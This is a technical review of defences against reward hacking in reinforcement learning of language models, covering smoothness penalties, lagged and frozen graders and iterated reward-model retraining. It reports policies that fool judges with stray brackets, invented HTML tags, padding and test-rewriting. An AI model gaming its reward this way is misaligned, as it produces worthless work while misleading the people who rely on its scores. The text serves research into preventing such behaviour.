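In the simplest case, each token is a single number and the layer's learned weights are all 1. With tokens at 0, s and −s, the slope of the first token's output with respect to its own input is (2s² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as s increases. The slope is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100.

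The theorem is less of a problem for text because a real model has a finite set of possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the size of these inputs is therefore bounded, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. That constant may still be too large to be useful, since the known bounds grow with text length and vector size, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains. Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that computes its weights from distances between tokens instead of products. Its constant holds for vectors of any size, but their bound on it still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

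Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited how much a whole language model's output can change for a given change in its input. They rescaled attention, took a weighted average of each block's input and output instead of adding them, removed the usual normalization layers, and capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

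| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10^264 is too loose to be useful in practice. The model's real sensitivity was probably far lower, because the calculation compounds the worst case of every layer. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

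The caps did make training steadier, since the same design diverged without them. Capping weights might also steady a text grader, even when the resulting bound is useless as a guarantee. But Newhouse and colleagues didn't train graders, and capping may reduce accuracy more or less in a model that outputs one score than in one that predicts tokens.

### Penalties on reward models

Engineers can also penalize a grader directly for changing its score when the meaning of the text stays the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, showed that reward models need this by altering a standard set of answer pairs in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing both answers or adding typing errors. Swapping the formats of right and wrong mathematical answers could reduce a leading model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Graders of robots may have the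 same weakness, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measures how often rewording a goal turns a failing score into a passing one.

The researchers then trained a reward model with a penalty on the difference between its scores for an answer and for a machine-written paraphrase of that answer. The table shows the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Test set | Original text, ordinary model | Original text, penalized model | Altered text, ordinary model | Altered text, penalized model |
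|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped with kinds of alteration that the model hadn't trained on, which suggests that the model learned more than how to recognize paraphrases. But accuracy on the original text fell on every set, and on the safety questions, the gap between original and altered text narrowed only because accuracy on the original text fell further. Even so, aligning a language model with the penalized model led to better outputs than aligning it with the unpenalized one in up to 59% of comparisons.

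Other methods work on the *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the grader's last layer computes its score. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained a reward model to keep generating text from the same hidden state it uses for scoring. On comparisons that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and were unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. With a tenth of the training data, it rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. The method preserves what the model learned before it became a grader, but it doesn't limit how steeply the score changes.

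*HARVE* (2026) makes the grader flat only in chosen directions. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Suppose there are two numbers, with weights 3 and 1, and a trick such as flattery raises only the first. If the first weight is set to zero, the trick no longer changes the score, and the second number counts as before. *HARVE* finds several such directions from a small set of paired good and hacked answers, and removes their effect on the score all at once. The edit made eight reward models harder to exploit and preserved their general ability. The method depends on someone having already found examples of the tricks.

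### Smoothness in the policy's weights

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) leave the grader unchanged and steer the policy towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on its reward. The method therefore doesn't require a distance between texts, although the argument for it relies on one.

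The policy is trained to maximize its expected reward minus γ times the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. This gradient is zero at the top of a peak, but training is noisy, so the policy is usually slightly off the top. At a distance of 0.1 from the top, the slope is 10 on a sharp peak with curvature 100 and 0.1 on a flat peak with curvature 1. The penalty is therefore 10,000 times larger on the sharp peak.

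Calculating the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. The researchers estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute g₁, the gradient of the loss, for a batch of answers. The loss falls as the reward rises.
2. Shift the weights by εg₁, which slightly lowers the reward.
3. Compute g₂, the gradient for the same answers at the shifted weights.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

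In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update reduces to g₂, apart from the clipping of large gradients. The policy therefore moves from its current point by the step that would be right at a slightly worse one. Computing the extra gradient lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

**Why flatness might mean accuracy.** Ackermann and colleagues argue that the penalty leads to flat peaks in the policy's weights, and that similar answers get similar scores on a flat peak. They prove the second claim when the policy's actions are points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise and the grader is smooth over that space. They also assume that true quality has a Lipschitz constant L, so two answers within a distance δ of each other differ in quality by at most Lδ. If their scores differ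 by more than that, the grader has misjudged their relative quality.

Let P be the share of answer pairs that are within δ but have scores more than K apart, where K is larger than Lδ. The grader's average loss on comparisons is then above the lowest possible loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). With Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, this comes to about 0.02.

The inequality shows that steep score differences between similar answers imply errors. Scores in a flat region can also be wrong, because a grader can overrate every answer there by the same amount. The inequality's assumptions also fit text badly, because true quality can differ sharply between similar answers, such as 42 and 43, and a suitable distance is hard to define, as the researchers acknowledge.

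The method can still work on arithmetic, because the expected reward can be flat in the policy's weights even when the grader isn't flat across texts. Suppose a policy with a single weight z answers 42 with probability p = σ(z) and 43 otherwise, and only 42 earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is p, and its slope in z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy is guessing (p = 0.5) but only 0.0099 when it is right 99% of the time. Once the policy is reliably right, small changes in z barely affect the expected reward, even though the grader separates the two answers sharply.

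The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The reward came from either a rule that checked the answer or a small language-model judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

| Policy size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
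| 0.5 billion, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty largely prevented this, but the policies were still less accurate than those trained with the rule. The size of the gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is less certain, because the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty on these problems and ran the larger model only once per setting.

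They did tune both penalties when training policies to follow general instructions. With a three-billion-parameter model, a judge preferred the policy's answers to reference answers in 59.2% of cases with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. With the two smaller models, the gradient penalty's lead over the KL penalty was only 1.6 points.

Two further results support the idea that the grader is more accurate in flat regions. In a summarization task, the policy's gradient and the grader's error on the policy's answers fell together. With a strong gradient penalty, the error dropped below its value at the start of training, which the researchers didn't observe with a KL penalty.

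The reward stayed fixed in all of these experiments. In co-training, every grader update could move the flat regions, so the policy might have to find them again.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study sensitivity to changes in the grader's weights. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above a baseline and less likely if it scores below. They calculate the smallest change to the grader's weights that would reverse this direction, and use the result while training the policy. On two benchmarks, their method had a better win rate than other methods in most cases. The idea may suit co-training, where each update changes the grader's weights, because a small update would not reverse the direction for an answer that needs a large change to reverse it.

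### Fluent answers far from the training text

A limit on how much a grader's score can change per edit constrains the score less as texts get further apart. If the limit is 0.1 per edit, an answer ten or more edits from every labelled example can have any score between 0 and 1, and almost any newly written 200-word answer is at least that far away. Smoothing certificates cover changes of only a few words, so they can protect a grader from typing errors, inserted phrases and small decorations, but not from a new kind of bad answer.

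A paraphrase penalty covers larger edits, because a paraphrase can change every word. But it only makes the grader consistent. If a bad answer already has a high score, the penalty pushes its paraphrases toward the same score, so the grader overrates more bad answers.

A policy can write entirely new answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to find responses that fooled leading reward models, without relying on human knowledge of the subject. It then added those responses to the reward model's training data rather than making the model smoother.

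The gradient penalty on the policy protects best against narrow exploits, such as an exact arrangement of brackets that loses its reward when the policy changes slightly. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour an exploit if the grader has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, where a small gradient would look reassuring. They didn't observe this in their experiments.

Solutions with fluent but faulty reasoning are a likely place for such a region. If a judge generally overlooks wrong sums in well-written solutions, like the one that got 31 from 5 + 8 + 28, a policy can change the wording, the layout and even the wrong total without losing any reward. The peak is then wide and flat, so the gradient penalty doesn't push the policy away from it.

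## What does a lagged copy of the grader buy?

A lagged copy of the grader smooths out noise and rapid swings in the grader, so the policy's reward changes gradually. However, the copy keeps rewarding flaws after the trained grader has stopped rewarding them. It also doesn't stop slow cycles between the policy and the grader, and it can make them worse.

The idea comes from deep Q-learning, where a lagged copy is called a target network and solves a different problem.

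### A learner chasing its own estimate

In Q-learning, a network estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. The network is trained to match targets computed partly from its own estimates for the next situation. If an action earns 1 point and the network's estimate for the next situation is 10, the target for the first estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, where the 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Both estimates depend on the same weights, so raising the first towards its target often raises the second, which raises the target too.

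Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained such a network to play Atari games. They cloned it at fixed intervals and used the latest clone to compute the targets. They reported that it performed worse without the clone.

A network with a single weight w shows why a lagged copy helps. Suppose the network's value estimate is w for the current situation and −w for the next, there is no reward, and the discount is 0.9. The target is then −0.9w, and the correct answer is w = 0. At a learning rate of 1.5, w goes from 1 to −1.85 and then to 3.42, so it diverges. If a lagged copy instead holds the target at −0.9 for four updates, w goes from 1 to −1.85, −0.43, −1.14 and −0.78. Each round of four updates shrinks w to 78% of its previous size, so it converges. At a learning rate of 0.5, w converges without a lagged copy.

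Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) analyzed the general case in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* and found that a target network can make training converge where ordinary updates diverge. This requires learning rates that don't shrink to zero, suitable regularization and a well-chosen interval between copies. If the learning rates shrink to zero, the target network doesn't affect whether training converges.

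Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the periodic clone with a running average, also known as Polyak averaging. After each update,

new copy = ρ × old copy + (1 − ρ) × trained network

They used ρ = 0.999 and kept lagged copies of both the actor and the critic. They expected the lag to slow learning, but found that the gain in stability greatly outweighed this. The copies raised the average score over five runs in 26 of 27 simulated control tasks. On a task with a hopping robot, the average was 0.68 with the copies and 0.08 without, on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planning algorithm scores 1. The best single runs were nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.92, so on that task the copies mainly made success more reliable.

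### The opponent moves the grader

In co-training, the grader usually learns from labels such as "reference answer" and "policy output", which don't depend on the scores it gives. If the policy stays fixed, this is ordinary supervised learning and needs no target network. The optimal grader changes because the policy's outputs change. A lagged copy doesn't correct this, because the trained grader still learns from each new batch and the copy only delays the effect on the reward.

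The original argument does apply to a grader that uses its own scores as training targets. It can also apply to the critic inside a policy's learning algorithm, if that critic learns from its own predictions of later reward.

The method that Fellows and colleagues use also carries over to co-training. They treat the copy as part of the system and calculate whether the combined update shrinks errors. In the xy game, let the policy train against a copy z of the grader's number y, with ρ = 0.995. At each step,

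x changes by −0.01z  
y changes by 0.01x  
z changes by 0.005(y − z)

The eigenvalues solve λ³ + 0.005λ² + 0.0000005 = 0, which gives −0.01 and 0.0025 ± 0.0066i, so the pair spirals outward. A full turn takes about 950 steps and multiplies the distance from the solution by about 11. Without the copy, a turn increases that distance by only 3%. When x reaches 0, the copy still reflects earlier values of y, so the copy pushes x further past the solution. A smaller ρ weakens this effect, but no value of ρ makes the pair converge.

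Lag can also destabilize a game that would otherwise converge. In −x² + 2xy − y²/4, only the grader's response keeps the policy near 0. The policy responds to the copy, so a slow copy delays that response even when the grader is fast. With a policy rate of 0.01 and a grader that responds instantly, the pair converges only if ρ is below about 0.98. At ρ = 0.995, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.8% a step.

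A lagged copy is better at removing disturbances that are short compared with its memory. If the grader's weights jitter independently at each update around a fixed value, the jitter in a copy with ρ = 0.995 is 5% as large. The same copy reduces a regular swing that repeats every 100 updates to 8% of its size, but a swing that repeats every 10,000 updates stays at 99%.

Beigi and colleagues, who use ρ = 0.995, say the lagged copy prevents oscillations in which the policy overfits to momentary states of the grader. This is plausible for rapid oscillations, but when the policy cycles between exploits over thousands of updates, the copy mostly adds delay.

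### How long the copy keeps paying for a flaw

If the trained grader stops rewarding a flaw all at once, and scores change in proportion to the weights, then after n further updates the lagged copy still gives the flaw a fraction ρⁿ of its old reward.

| ρ | Updates until half is left | Left after 100 updates | Updates until 10% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 69 | 37% | About 230 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 61% | About 460 |
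| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | About 2,300 |

A running-average copy with ρ = 0.995 rewards the flaw as much in total as about 200 updates at the full rate would. A clone replaced every 400 updates has about the same average age, but it stops rewarding the flaw entirely within 400 updates. After 400 updates, the running average still rewards it at 13% of the full rate. Real graders follow these figures only roughly, because averaging two graders' weights doesn't necessarily average their scores.

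A smaller reward for a flaw doesn't necessarily weaken the policy's incentive to produce it. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as one of 0.6 if the answers in a group differ only in whether they contain the flaw. The policy changes direction only when the lagged copy starts to rank answers without the flaw above those with it.

The lagged copy starts to prefer clean answers sooner if the trained grader penalizes the flaw than if it ignores it. Suppose the flaw used to add 1 to the score, and clean answers score 0.2 higher on everything else. At ρ = 0.995, the copy's ranking reverses after about 102 updates if the trained grader now subtracts 1 for the flaw, and after about 321 if it only stops adding 1.

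During that delay the policy may stop producing clean answers. Suppose half its answers are flawed at first, and the odds of a flawed answer rise by 2% with each policy update while the flaw is rewarded. After 102 updates, 88% of answers are flawed, and 63% of groups of eight still include a clean one to learn from. After 321 updates, only one answer in 577 is clean, and about 1.4% of groups include one. Nearly all the other groups provide no training signal against the flaw, even though the copy now ranks clean answers higher.

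The delay is therefore harmless if the policy changes little while the copy catches up, or if something such as a KL penalty keeps clean answers common. It is dangerous when the policy learns quickly and the flaw is easy to repeat. In Damani and colleagues' test-rewriting experiment, a lagged copy would have given the policy more time to converge on cheating.

These delays are counted in grader updates, so they span more policy updates when the grader is updated less often. With one grader update per five policy updates, a half-life of 138 grader updates lasts about 690 policy updates. The music system of Wu and colleagues made 67 grader updates, after which a lagged copy with ρ = 0.995 would still have had 71% of its weight on the initial grader.

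If the lagged copy moves only when the trained grader updates, a gate on those updates can make the delay indefinite. Suppose the trained grader learns to catch a flaw, and the gate closes before the copy has caught up. The copy then keeps rewarding the flaw, and the gate stays closed because the trained grader already catches it. Updating the copy even while the gate is closed avoids this.

### Tests that remove only the averaging

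Tests of averaging alone mostly concern parts of the system other than the grader, and their results are mixed. *Echo* (2026) trains simulated robots using an auxiliary policy, and computes the critic's targets from an averaged copy of that policy. It compares no averaging with a copy that moves a tenth of the way toward the current auxiliary policy at each update, equivalent to ρ = 0.9. Averaging raised the final return by 210 on the Hopper task and 369 on Ant, but lowered it by 687 on Walker. It also made results more consistent between runs on Hopper and Ant, and less consistent on Walker. The half-life at ρ = 0.9 is under seven updates, so these results are only weak evidence about ρ = 0.995.

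*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (2026) varied an averaging coefficient in an image experiment. The best final reward was 1.000 with a coefficient of 0, 0.984 with 0.5, 0.818 with 0.9 and 0.541 with 1. The experiment used a single random seed and wasn't designed to test a co-trained grader.

For graders of text, averaging is usually combined with other techniques. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) treats it as optional and uses it only in the final experiment, together with a replay buffer. When ρ = 1, the copy never changes, like the fixed grader that did worse than one that kept learning in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

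The strongest evidence for averaging is still the comparison by Lillicrap and colleagues, whose critic learned from its own estimates. A co-trained grader doesn't usually do that, so we shouldn't expect the same gain.

### A limit on how far the reward may move

Averaging moves the copy a fixed fraction of the way towards the trained grader at each update, so a large change in the grader still causes a large change in reward. A more direct approach is to limit how much the reward can change per update. If a flaw used to get a reward of 1 and the trained grader now gives it 0, a limit of 0.005 per update brings the reward to 0 after 200 updates. With a copy at ρ = 0.995, the reward starts falling at the same rate, but 37% of it remains after 200 updates.

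*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for learning a reward from an expert's behaviour. Reward functions are judged by how probable the expert's actions are under the optimal policy for that reward. Calculating this probability would require training a new policy for every candidate reward. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) therefore keeps the current policy fixed and uses an approximation based on how much more reward the expert earns than that policy.

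The approximation gets worse as the reward moves away from the current one. Let ε be the largest change in the reward for any action in any situation. Chen and colleagues proved that

true objective ≥ approximation − Cε

At the current reward, ε is 0 and the two sides are equal, so any new reward that raises the right-hand side also raises the true objective. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, no update makes the expert's actions less probable.

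The proof assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and a policy that is exactly optimal for each reward. The constant is

C = 2A/(1 − γ)² + [(5 − γ)AR + (2 + γ − γ²)A ln A]/(1 − γ)⁴

where A is the number of actions, R the largest reward and γ the discount. For CartPole, a simple balancing task with two actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, C is about 111,374.

This constant is so large that the guarantee has no practical value. With γ = 0.9, changing each reward by at most ε can raise the approximation by at most 20ε, while the penalty is 111,374ε, so the right-hand side is highest when the reward doesn't change. The same is true in general, because the approximation can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ). The exact procedure therefore satisfies its guarantee by never updating the reward. The researchers mention in a footnote that the bound may already be at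 a local maximum, but they don't address that problem in the paper.

The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces the theoretical constant C with an adjustable weight. PIRO measures how much the reward changes on a sample of the expert's and the policy's actions. If the change is more than 1.5 times a target, the weight rises by half, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, the weight falls by a third. The policy also trains for only a few rounds between reward updates. These changes make the method usable, but the guarantee no longer applies. On CartPole, the final score was 313.6 with the adjustable weight, compared with 19.1 with C.

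Chen and colleagues also tested PIRO on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. The most informative comparison is with ML-IRL, an earlier method that uses nearly the same training loop but doesn't limit the change in reward.

| Task | Expert | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
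| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| AntMaze, small | 35.6 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Turning a pen in a robotic hand | 1,063 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO did better on every task, with the clearest gains in the mazes and the pen task. Its training curves were steadier overall, although they fluctuated in the mazes. Several adversarial methods in the same comparison did far worse (AIRL scored 13.5 on Hopper), so some may have been poorly tuned for these tasks.

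It is less certain that the limit on the reward caused the gains. The settings listed for all nine tasks include only one reward step per round. At the start of that step the reward hasn't changed yet, and the penalty's gradient is undefined at zero change, so the penalty's effect on the step depends on how the code handles that case. ML-IRL also uses shrinking step sizes, so the two methods may differ in more than the limit.

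None of these experiments involved a language model; Chen and colleagues leave that to future work. The theory would be even less useful for language models, because C is about 10¹⁴ with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, and it is infinite without discounting. PIRO's adjustable limit doesn't depend on C, so engineers could still try it on a text grader by measuring how much each update changes the scores of a fixed sample of answers.

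The researchers also tested whether a finished reward could guide a policy under new conditions. They learned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, added wind to the simulation, and used the same reward to obtain a policy for the changed task. The policy usually landed successfully, which is modest evidence that the reward captured something about good landings beyond the conditions in which it was learned.

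## What happens when the grader is frozen between rounds?

While the grader is frozen, the policy trains against a fixed reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning may converge. But the policy may converge on an exploit, which keeps earning reward until the next retraining. Freezing therefore protects a run only if rounds end early enough and the grader is retrained on labels the exploit can't corrupt.

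Each round has the same steps:

1. Hold the grader fixed and train the policy for K updates.
2. Collect outputs from the new policy.
3. Label the outputs and retrain the grader on them.

Engineers usually choose K in advance rather than letting a measurement determine it, as a gate would. Unlike with a lagged copy, no second grader learns in the background, so the grader learns about everything the policy did in a round all at once, after the round ends.

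### Where a fixed reward leads

With a fixed reward r and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's answers contains a flaw, the flaw adds 1 to the score, and β is 0.1. The best policy multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by about 22,000, so training that converges perfectly would produce a policy whose answers are flawed 96% of the time.

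*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the grader is frozen, true quality improves at first and then often declines.

A fixed reward within each round doesn't guarantee that successive rounds converge, either. In the game −x² + 2xy − y²/4, only the grader's response keeps the policy near 0. Suppose the policy learns at a rate of 0.01 and the grader moves to its optimum, y = 4x, after every round. During a round, the distance between x and y grows by 2% a step, so a round of K steps multiplies x by 4 − 3 × 1.02^K. A round of 14 steps leaves x at 4% of its starting value. With 25 steps, x overshoots to −92% of it, and from 26 steps on the pair diverges. With 50 steps, each round leaves x on the other side of 0 and four times as far away.

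### How long can a round last?

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) measured how quickly policies learn to fool a frozen judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions. They were then trained with GRPO on 5,473 grade-school mathematics problems for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. Each step used eight problems, with eight answers to each. The eight judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

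The study fixed each judge's acceptance threshold at the start so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. It then tracked the *fooled fraction*, the proportional fall in the judge's rejection rate for wrong answers. If a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers at first and 40% later, the fooled fraction is 0.5.

The table covers the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training against the judges. AUC is the chance that a judge initially scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

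| Judge | AUC | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 | Average fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
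| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

Across the 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less.

How quickly the policy learned to fool the judge was harder to predict. Two comparisons chosen in advance contradicted the theory that this depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The three-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the seven-billion-parameter one had over the larger policy, yet its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. AUC had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.3, compared with 0.15 for the gap in ability, but both intervals include zero. The most promising of eight other predictors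 did no better than AUC when tested on three new judges.

An engineer therefore can't calculate a safe K from a judge's initial accuracy. The step counts also come from one training recipe, with small models and no KL penalty. But they show how short a safe round can be, because the fooled fraction reached 0.3 within 50 steps in every pairing.

Ending a round early sacrifices accuracy only if the policy would have kept improving, and here the possible gains were small. No pairing raised held-out accuracy by more than four percentage points when the policy always chose its most probable next token. With the correct answers as the reward, the same recipe raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose early under most judges, often after the fooled fraction had passed 0.3. In the four pairings the study checked,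 this rise came mostly from the policy's samples concentrating on answers it already preferred.

### What updating the grader adds

Two experiments compare the extremes of round length, a grader that stays frozen for the whole run and one that learns at every step.

In *Cooper* (2025), Hong, Yan and colleagues trained models on 10,000 mathematics problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter grader reads the reference answer along with the policy's solution. With the grader frozen, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, began to fall at about step 120. Accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52% while the average reward rose to nearly 1.0, and then kept falling.

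| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Frozen grader | Updated grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 54.63% | 57.55% | 29.70% | 58.05% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 29.58% | 34.20% | 20.70% | 34.88% |

Updating the grader clearly prevented the collapse, but the updates also brought in outside knowledge. For each problem, a rule-based checker compares the policy's answers with the reference, and one that passes becomes the good example. A helper model then rewrites this solution to end in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms the error. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 96% of those the checker accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. The good examples are therefore almost always correct, and the grader learns from them without picking up the checker's tendency to reject unusual formats.

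Rules alone did nearly as well as the updated grader, trailing by half a point on the Qwen model, so much of the protection may have come from the checker. Hong and colleagues don't report the run that would settle this, in which the grader learns from the same kind of pairs before training begins and then stays frozen.

The helper makes each bad example from a correct solution that the policy wrote, not from one of the policy's own exploits. Both solutions in a pair therefore share the policy's current style and differ mainly in whether the answer is right. This may be why the updates worked, since the grader can't tell the two apart by a trick of formatting or tone that appears in both. The grader's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout, with fluctuations below half a point, so average accuracy gave little sign of whether the policy could exploit the grader.

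Ye and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-5-Chat and tested a frozen discriminator as its reward. They first trained the small model on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one pass through the data, then held it fixed while they trained the discriminator on its outputs for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the small model further. After about 300 steps, the small model began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from GPT-5-Chat's style. The discriminator had learned to recognize the faults the small model had before this last stage, but the small model soon changed.

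The discriminator that kept learning received a new batch of the teacher's answers at every step, so it could soon easily identify answers much longer than the teacher's. The teacher provides the outside reference here, as the checker does in *Cooper*. Without the discriminator's initial training, the final score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from plain imitation.

### Rounds with new labels

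Periodic retraining is common when the labels come from people, because people can't label outputs at every step. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges. In each round, this model compared pairs of the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from the comparisons. The policy then trained on the new model's scores for 6,000 steps.

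In the first round, the policy's true score, as measured by the large model, became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the same point kept a positive true score at that distance. The gap between the small model's scores and the true ones shrank with every round, but most of the improvement came by the third, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Within each round, the gap still widened as the policy moved far from its starting point.

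The researchers tested several ways to carry information from one round to the next. The best was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. This worked better than using only the newest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, partly because it gave the reward model more data.

The choice of starting policy mattered at least as much. Restarting the policy from its original weights in every round was the most reliable option. A policy that continued from the previous round's weights exploited the reward model again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs. Starting from a weighted average of earlier weights improved results steadily, but didn't fix the runs with the worst exploitation.

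Restarting the policy discards any exploit it has learned, while the labelled examples of that exploit remain in the grader's data. However, the policy also has to relearn everything useful, which limits how far it can improve in any one round.

### Rounds without new labels

Some methods retrain the grader without new judgments. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a round of training improves the policy. They pair each answer from the new policy with one from the old policy, label the new one as better, and train the grader on the pairs.

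If the policy learned an exploit during the round, these labels train the reward model to score it higher. Suppose the old policy wrote concise answers and the new one pads them because the frozen reward model scored padding highly. The padded answer is then labeled the better one in every pair, and the retrained model scores padding even higher. Freezing therefore does more harm than a delay in correcting the flaw would, because retraining strengthens it.

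Shi and colleagues added two safeguards. They keep the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and stop if it wins less than 60% of comparisons. They also drop pairs in which the old answer scores higher than the new one by more than a standard deviation. But both tests use the old reward model's scores, so an exploit that this model scores highly passes them. The safeguards catch a policy that got worse by those scores, or labels that clearly contradict them. Separately, preferring the shortest of the above-average answers when training the policy gives some protection against padding.

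The method still worked over two rounds. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where the policy was already strong and its newer answers were presumably better more often. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. The retrained reward model also helped a different policy, from the Mistral family, which reached 46.8%, compared with 42.0% using the original reward model.

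Restarting the reward model from its original weights each round may have limited the damage from wrong labels, because errors didn't build up in the weights. Its training data also included comparisons that the original model had labelled, which may have helped. The researchers warn that the policy may over-optimize if rounds continue without limit.

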